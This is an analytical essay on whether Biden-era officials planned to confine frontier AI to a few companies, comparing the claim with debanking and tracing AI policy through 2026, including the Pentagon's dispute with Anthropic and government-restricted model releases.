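An official could easily have made the prediction in May 2024. That April, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had said that frontier models, the most capable of their time, cost about $100 million to train, and that those then in training would cost closer to $1 billion. Few start-ups can raise that much. Horowitz's wording in July fits this reading closely, since "will be able to" describes what companies can manage, not what officials will allow. His rebuttal also fits, because distillation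 is a good answer to the claim that small companies can't afford good models, but not to the claim that the government will ban them.

The case for a threat rests on more than the word "permit" in Andreessen's account, because proposals to license AI developers were circulating in Washington. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. A licence that only large firms could afford would have much of the effect Andreessen feared, even if no official forbade start-ups. He had also watched the FDIC slow banks' crypto projects through letters and questions, so he had grounds for taking an official's spoken remark seriously even if no rule backed it.

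The officials may also have said something in between. Suppose one of them said that only two or three companies would be able to build the most powerful models, and that the government would have to oversee those companies closely. Both would be ordinary opinions for a national security official. An investor in start-ups could conclude that officials had described an industry with no place for his companies, and over several retellings their prediction that there would be no AI start-ups could turn into a statement that the government would not allow any.

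The order of the accounts makes this, or a plain prediction, more likely than an outright threat. In July the partners were trying to explain to friends and family why they supported Trump, and an instruction to stop funding AI companies would have been their best explanation. Neither man mentioned one in the passages that Fortune and Techdirt quoted. Horowitz described a belief about the market, and Andreessen described an executive order that might produce a cartel. Andreessen may have recalled or revealed more later, so the omission doesn't show that he invented the instruction. But it is a reason to give the July wording more weight than the later versions, which he told when the story had become part of his account of why Trump deserved to win.

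### Replies from Altman and from a Biden adviser

Weiss asked Altman about Andreessen's claim, since OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three companies in the alleged plan. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reported his reply: "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." He added that he wanted regulation only for "new and untested" work at the frontier. His denial is limited evidence because he was not at a16z's meetings. His company also stood to gain from a protected market, so he had an obvious interest in denying that anyone had offered one. The denial is still useful because a plan to run AI through OpenAI and one or two rivals would have needed their cooperation at some point.

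In March 2025, Ezra Klein of the New York Times interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI. According to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)*, Klein raised the claim about two or three companies, and Buchanan's answer "sidesteps a direct yes or no". But Buchanan's description of the administration's policy conflicts with Andreessen's. He said the Biden team had been "building a foundation" for a technology that would arrive after it left office, and that its successors would have to decide how to regulate it. In Klein's summary of what he had heard, the administration had done very little to hold AI back and had asked companies only to share safety data.

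Members of the Trump administration have endorsed Andreessen's account but have not added firsthand testimony. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that when the Weiss clip circulated again in March 2026, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, replied "True" and said that Biden's AI staff had gone on to work at Anthropic. Sacks did not say how he knew what officials had told a16z.

### What the administration's AI policies did

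Biden signed his main executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies to notify the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences), and to report how they protected the model and how it had done in safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release it. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Reaching that threshold would have cost roughly $140 million. The Nvidia H100, then the standard chip for training, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations take some 70 million chip-hours, at about $2 an hour. Nearly all start-ups were far below the threshold, so the reporting duty fell on the large firms that the alleged plan was supposed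 to protect.

On 30 January 2024, four months before the meetings, Andreessen told the economist Tyler Cowen that the order's direct commands were "quite benign", according to Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024). He said that people drafting it had discussed much worse ideas. His complaint was that it encouraged some 15 agencies to claim authority over AI in undefined ways. This is a better argument than the one about a cartel. Vague authority can favour big firms even if nobody intends it to, because they can afford lawyers to deal with 15 agencies and a new company can't. Smaller firms could also have come under the reporting rule later, if the government lowered the threshold or as chips got cheaper each year. But the order also told agencies to promote competition in AI and to help small developers get access to computing power and data, which is evidence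 against a plan to get rid of them.

The Commerce Department's report of 30 July 2024 is the hardest document to reconcile with Andreessen's story. It dealt with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Start-ups depend heavily on these models because they can build on them without paying for training. Andreessen told Douthat that officials had said the days of releasing code on the internet were "over". He and Horowitz said that one of the officials they had met was Raimondo, who headed the Commerce Department. Two months after the meetings, her department found too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models. It recommended that the government watch for dangers and keep the ability to act if they appeared. The executive order had set the report's deadline nine months earlier, and the department had collected public comments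 in February and March, so the report was not a hurried answer to a16z's podcast.

Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 comes closer to the "cocoon" Andreessen described. It told intelligence agencies to help protect American AI developers from foreign spies, and made the AI Safety Institute the companies' main contact in government. The institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. These measures brought national security agencies and a handful of leading companies closer together. But guarding a company's secrets from China doesn't protect it from competitors, and the memorandum also called for making it easier for the government to buy from newer suppliers and for giving researchers, including those at small businesses, more computing resources. Outsiders can't check the memorandum's classified annex.

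Of the four policies, only the export rule of January 2025 would have imposed hard limits. It capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could buy, with exemptions for 18 close allies and for orders of up to about 1,700 chips. It also required a licence to send the parameters of the most powerful closed models, defined by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, to most of the world, but it did not cover open-weight models. Large American cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, which smaller competitors would have struggled to obtain, so the rule favoured large companies. But it did not limit who could train or sell a model inside the United States. Nvidia and Oracle, two of the biggest companies it affected, strongly criticised it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, two days before companies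 had to start complying with most of it.

None of these policies restricted AI development to two or three firms, and the Commerce report, published in mid-2024, recommended against restrictions on open models. The record doesn't rule out a plan for a second Biden term, when Andreessen said much of it would happen. But officials who intended to end the release of open models in 2025 would have had little reason to publish that recommendation.

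### Money for AI start-ups

Investors did not behave as if Washington were about to close the industry to new companies. Private investment in American AI companies rose from $67.2 billion in 2023 to $109.1 billion in 2024, and the number of newly funded companies rose from 897 to 1,073, according to Stanford University's AI Index. In May 2024, the month of the meetings, a16z joined a $6 billion funding round for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been announced less than a year earlier. That September, before the election, it helped put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever had founded in June.

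The investment totals are weak evidence of what officials told Andreessen, because investors who had not been at the meetings could not have reacted to a private warning. His own firm's investments are more informative. By September he had endorsed Trump and may have been betting on a Trump victory, but the polls were close, and $1 billion is a lot for a group of investors to put into a new frontier developer if one of them believed that the government would forbid it to exist if Trump lost. AI investment also went increasingly to a few companies. OpenAI and xAI together raised $18.6 billion in 2024, about a sixth of Stanford's total for the country, which is roughly what someone predicting high costs and few frontier developers would have expected.

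## The comparison in AI policy arguments, 2024 to 2026

Andreessen based his warning about AI partly on what officials told him in Washington in May 2024 and partly on the treatment of crypto firms, which he described to Douthat as the beginning of what he expected for AI. The argument from precedent would have some force even if he had never met the officials.

### The argument in steps

Put together, his remarks to Rogan, Weiss and Douthat make an argument like this:

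1. Officials dislike a lawful activity but cannot ban it, or do not want to answer for a ban.
2. The activity depends on a service that a few firms supply, and officials have power over those firms.
3. Officials let the firms know what they want, and the firms drop the customers concerned.
4. Each firm appears to have made its own decision, so the customers have no order to challenge in court.
5. If a few closely supervised companies come to supply AI, and most people rely on it, officials will be able to do the same to almost any speech or business.

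Steps 1 to 4 fairly describe what FDIC officials did over payday lending, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain why AI would be different, and can't just say that officials don't behave this way. Step 5 doesn't require a secret plan, because if there are few suppliers and officials have power over them, someone in office will eventually be tempted to use that power.

AI could also be a more precise tool than a bank account. A bank can keep a customer or drop one, and a dropped customer notices. A company can change how its chatbot answers questions on one subject for all users overnight, and few of them would know.

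### Where banks and AI developers differ

Unlike banks, AI developers in 2024 had no charters or government examiners. Biden's executive order required reports from the largest developers, but an official who wanted OpenAI to drop a customer could not have threatened its supervisory rating or held up its next application. Large technology companies do depend on the government for contracts and export licences, and they face antitrust cases. Officials can use these as threats, but they are clumsier than on-site bank supervision.

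The targets differ too. In the debanking story, officials act through banks against businesses they dislike. In Andreessen's story about AI, the disfavoured businesses are start-ups, and the closest equivalents to the banks are suppliers of chips and cloud computing. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, and many start-ups rent theirs from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They need that service every day, much as a payday lender needs a bank to process its debits. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, which showed that a cloud company can cut off a lawful business, although no evidence has emerged that an official ordered it to.

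In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained certain powerful models. Lawyers call such checks "know your customer" rules, a term from banking. But the proposal dealt with foreign customers, and it would not have put examiners into cloud companies or given officials a say over which American start-ups those companies served.

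Another difference is that anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it on their own machines, even if the supplier withdraws it. A business that loses its bank has no comparable fallback for dollar payments. The law may also protect AI companies better than crypto firms, because government pressure over what a model tells people concerns speech, and the *Vullo* ruling would apply if someone could prove that pressure.

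### What a16z has put in writing

a16z first set debanking beside AI in a manifesto dated 5 July 2024, eleven days before the podcast in which its founders endorsed Trump. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, used "Little Tech" as their name for start-ups and listed the ways in which they thought the government had become hostile to them. One complaint was that agencies had used investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble blockchain companies, and that they were getting permission to do the same to AI. Another was that agencies were pressing banks to cut off "disfavored startups and founders".

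These are separate items on the list. The parallel they drew between crypto and AI was about aggressive enforcement. They did not argue that officials would use AI companies as they had used banks, and they did not mention the May meetings. They attributed the hostility partly to "explicit decisions" and partly to "inertial drift", whereas Andreessen described a plan to Rogan that November.

Most of the manifesto is about regulatory capture. It argues that big companies win rules that new companies cannot afford to follow, and that the result is a cartel. That became a16z's main argument on AI once Trump was in office. In a March 2025 post on the firm's advice to the White House, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) asked the government to punish harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. They pointed out that some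 start-ups have no lawyer on staff, but did not mention debanking.

The comparison is also absent from a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which has nine proposals. It mentions banks only to argue that outdated rules on testing models stop them from using AI against hackers. The firm's case for pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, is also about cost. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* says that a patchwork of state rules may burden large platforms but has "the power to cripple Little Tech". The firm's crypto arm still writes about debanking, and more carefully than Andreessen spoke about it. a16z crypto's *The problem with debanking* accepts that banks may close accounts over suspicious activity or to save on compliance, and uses "debanking" only for closures that officials improperly bring about.

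Federal pre-emption of state AI laws is in tension with the debanking argument. Someone who fears informal pressure from federal officials has a reason to want power over AI spread among fifty states, because a company can more easily resist hints from one governor than from its only regulator. a16z could answer that it wants Washington to lead but regulate lightly. That position is coherent, but it relies on future officials to show restraint, which Andreessen's debanking story gives reason to doubt.

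The firm distinguishes between large and small companies, but it also has investments in both. It has backed OpenAI and xAI as well as many start-ups, and Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* charged that the agenda amounts to opposing a Federal Trade Commission that stops fraud, because fraud enforcement could hurt a16z's portfolio. The charge of self-interest is fair but limited, and a16z hardly hides its interest. The charge about fraud looks weaker now, because the later roadmap asks Congress to give enforcement agencies more money and staff for fraud cases.

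Top White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress regularly call Andreessen's firm, a16z, before anyone else outside government when they consider moves that would affect AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). They usually speak to its chief lobbyist, Collin McCune. In August 2025 the firm also helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

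In a 2026 a16z conversation, *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, McCune and his colleague Matt Perault said they consider it licensing to require a model to reach a certain score on a government test before release. Perault said they object to some voluntary schemes on similar grounds. If companies that pass a review get a benefit such as protection from lawsuits, and small companies find the review harder to pass, the scheme puts them at a disadvantage even though it is optional. McCune praised Trump, Sacks and "our former colleague" Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, for their leadership on AI, and within months the White House was reviewing models before their release.

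### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first large test of the argument under Trump began as a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful use". On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Two days later, Sacks endorsed the clip of Andreessen in a post that linked Biden's AI staff to Anthropic. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America.

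It was an odd moment to revive the clip, because Andreessen had warned of officials who would dictate to AI companies, and Sacks used the warning against a company that was resisting the government's terms. The government can decide what it buys, and an army has good reasons not to let a supplier choose its missions. But the Pentagon went further and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can keep a company out of other contractors' Pentagon work as well as its own Pentagon contracts. This resembles debanking in structure because it gets third parties to drop the target.

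Unlike Operation Choke Point, the supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was a formal order, so the company could sue. The designation had two versions, issued under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the company applied for a rehearing on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

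### Model reviews and restrictions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The White House objected when Anthropic then wanted to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that officials cited security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well. The pressure was informal, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The government's leverage was the threat of worsening an already bad relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

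Officials then drafted an executive order that would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called it off that day, after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, relayed reports that Sacks feared the review would work as a licence in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The a16z lobbyists shared this worry about voluntary schemes, which comes from the same suspicion of informal power as the complaint about debanking.

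Trump signed a shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, as Sen explained in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review, give the government up to 30 days' access and help choose the "trusted partners" who see it early. The order is formal and binds the agencies, but companies take part voluntarily. One clause states that the order authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has quoted that clause against the administration.

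Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic, which had unveiled the models only days earlier, took both offline for everyone, presumably because a public service can't easily check each user's nationality. The formal order, issued under an existing law, went much further than Biden's reporting rule.

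On 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that about 20 customers had the administration's approval to use it. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it should not become "the long-term default". That evening Anthropic announced that the government would let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5, which Anthropic had pitched as the safer of the two, stayed offline.

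The restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol is the closest match so far to Andreessen's argument. Officials made a request, a private company carried it out, and a start-up outside the group of approved customers had no government order to challenge in court. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a rival's models and had reason to fear the same. This gave officials an informal power over AI developers similar to the power bank examiners have over banks.

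The comparison is imperfect because officials kept out nearly everyone rather than singling out a trade or a point of view. OpenAI expected the restriction to last a matter of weeks, and officials gave a security reason that outsiders could at least debate. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, challenged it after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, which he said showed no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

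The James Madison Institute is more worried about what such a system could become. It argues that while a developer needs government approval to earn revenue from a finished model, the government can ask for concessions unrelated to safety. The institute points to China, where a light registration scheme became a licensing system as regulators began to withhold approval until models met their ideological requirements.

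### The reactions

Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, accused Andreessen and Horowitz of inconsistency because they had said they backed Trump to protect AI from government control, and Trump was now controlling it. Masnick concluded that they had really wanted access. In their July 2024 podcast, they complained that Biden would not see them and that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had ignored at least half a dozen meeting requests, and they spoke warmly of a three-hour dinner with Trump.

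The quotations are damaging, but they don't prove that policy was a pretext. At that dinner the two men also discussed Trump's promise to repeal Biden's executive order, which Trump kept on his first day back in office. In the same podcast, Horowitz objected to regulating AI in anticipation of dangers that might never come, but said the government should regulate "when things start happening that do need regulation". A model that can find serious flaws in widely used software arguably meets that standard. That would justify some kind of review, but it is harder to argue that it would justify having officials approve OpenAI's customers.

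Andreessen returned to Rogan's podcast in May 2026. The summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026) lists censorship and centralised power among the worries they discussed. a16z posted the episode on 20 May, so it can't be a response to the administration's actions in June.

Sacks responded by putting much of the blame on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who he said had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". He also criticised the restrictions. In a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Sacks wrote that Trump had been right to favour innovation and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". He had also tried to stop the May order, so his position on government review was consistent.

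Adam Thierer, of the libertarian R Street Institute, blamed the administration. In remarks published in R Street's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight*, he said its priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic" and the proposed vetting was "not voluntary at all". He did not want "politically unfavored actors" to have to pull models off the market late on a Friday to satisfy officials. Thierer, who usually wants less regulation, was making nearly the same complaint as Andreessen had about debanking. Although they come from opposite ends of politics, the Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both described the new system as licensing in all but name.

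### The review framework in late 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework the June order called for. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The next day officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. Five Democratic senators had asked the White House for its testing criteria and its grounds for restricting Anthropic, 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

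The framework leaves out open-weight models, which helps the many start-ups that build on them. Large companies had lobbied for this exemption. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt restrictions that protected their lead, according to reporting that Techdirt quoted in August. Masnick still considered the framework much worse for small companies than Biden's policy, because only the large ones had seen the rules. Stan (2026) reported on 9 September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that a coalition of groups from left and right had asked the White House to publish the rules. The rules were still secret the following day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

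On 29 September the administration announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the announcement. Such cooperation is easier for companies that officials already invite to meetings. A start-up training a closed model has to guess whether it will cross a classified threshold.
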